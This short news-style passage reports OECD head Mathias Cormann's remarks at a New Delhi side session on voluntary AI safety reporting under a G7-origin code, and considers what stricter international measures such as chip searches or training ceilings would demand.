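At the New Delhi side session, Mathias Cormann, who heads the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), said that trust comes from inclusion and objective evidence. He said 25 organisations in nine countries had reported on their safety practices under a voluntary code that began with the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. Reporting has spread beyond the governments that wrote the code, but companies are asked only to describe what they do. A core group that wanted other countries to search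 for hidden chips or enforce a training ceiling would be asking for much more, and might have to offer them a vote or a share of the benefits.
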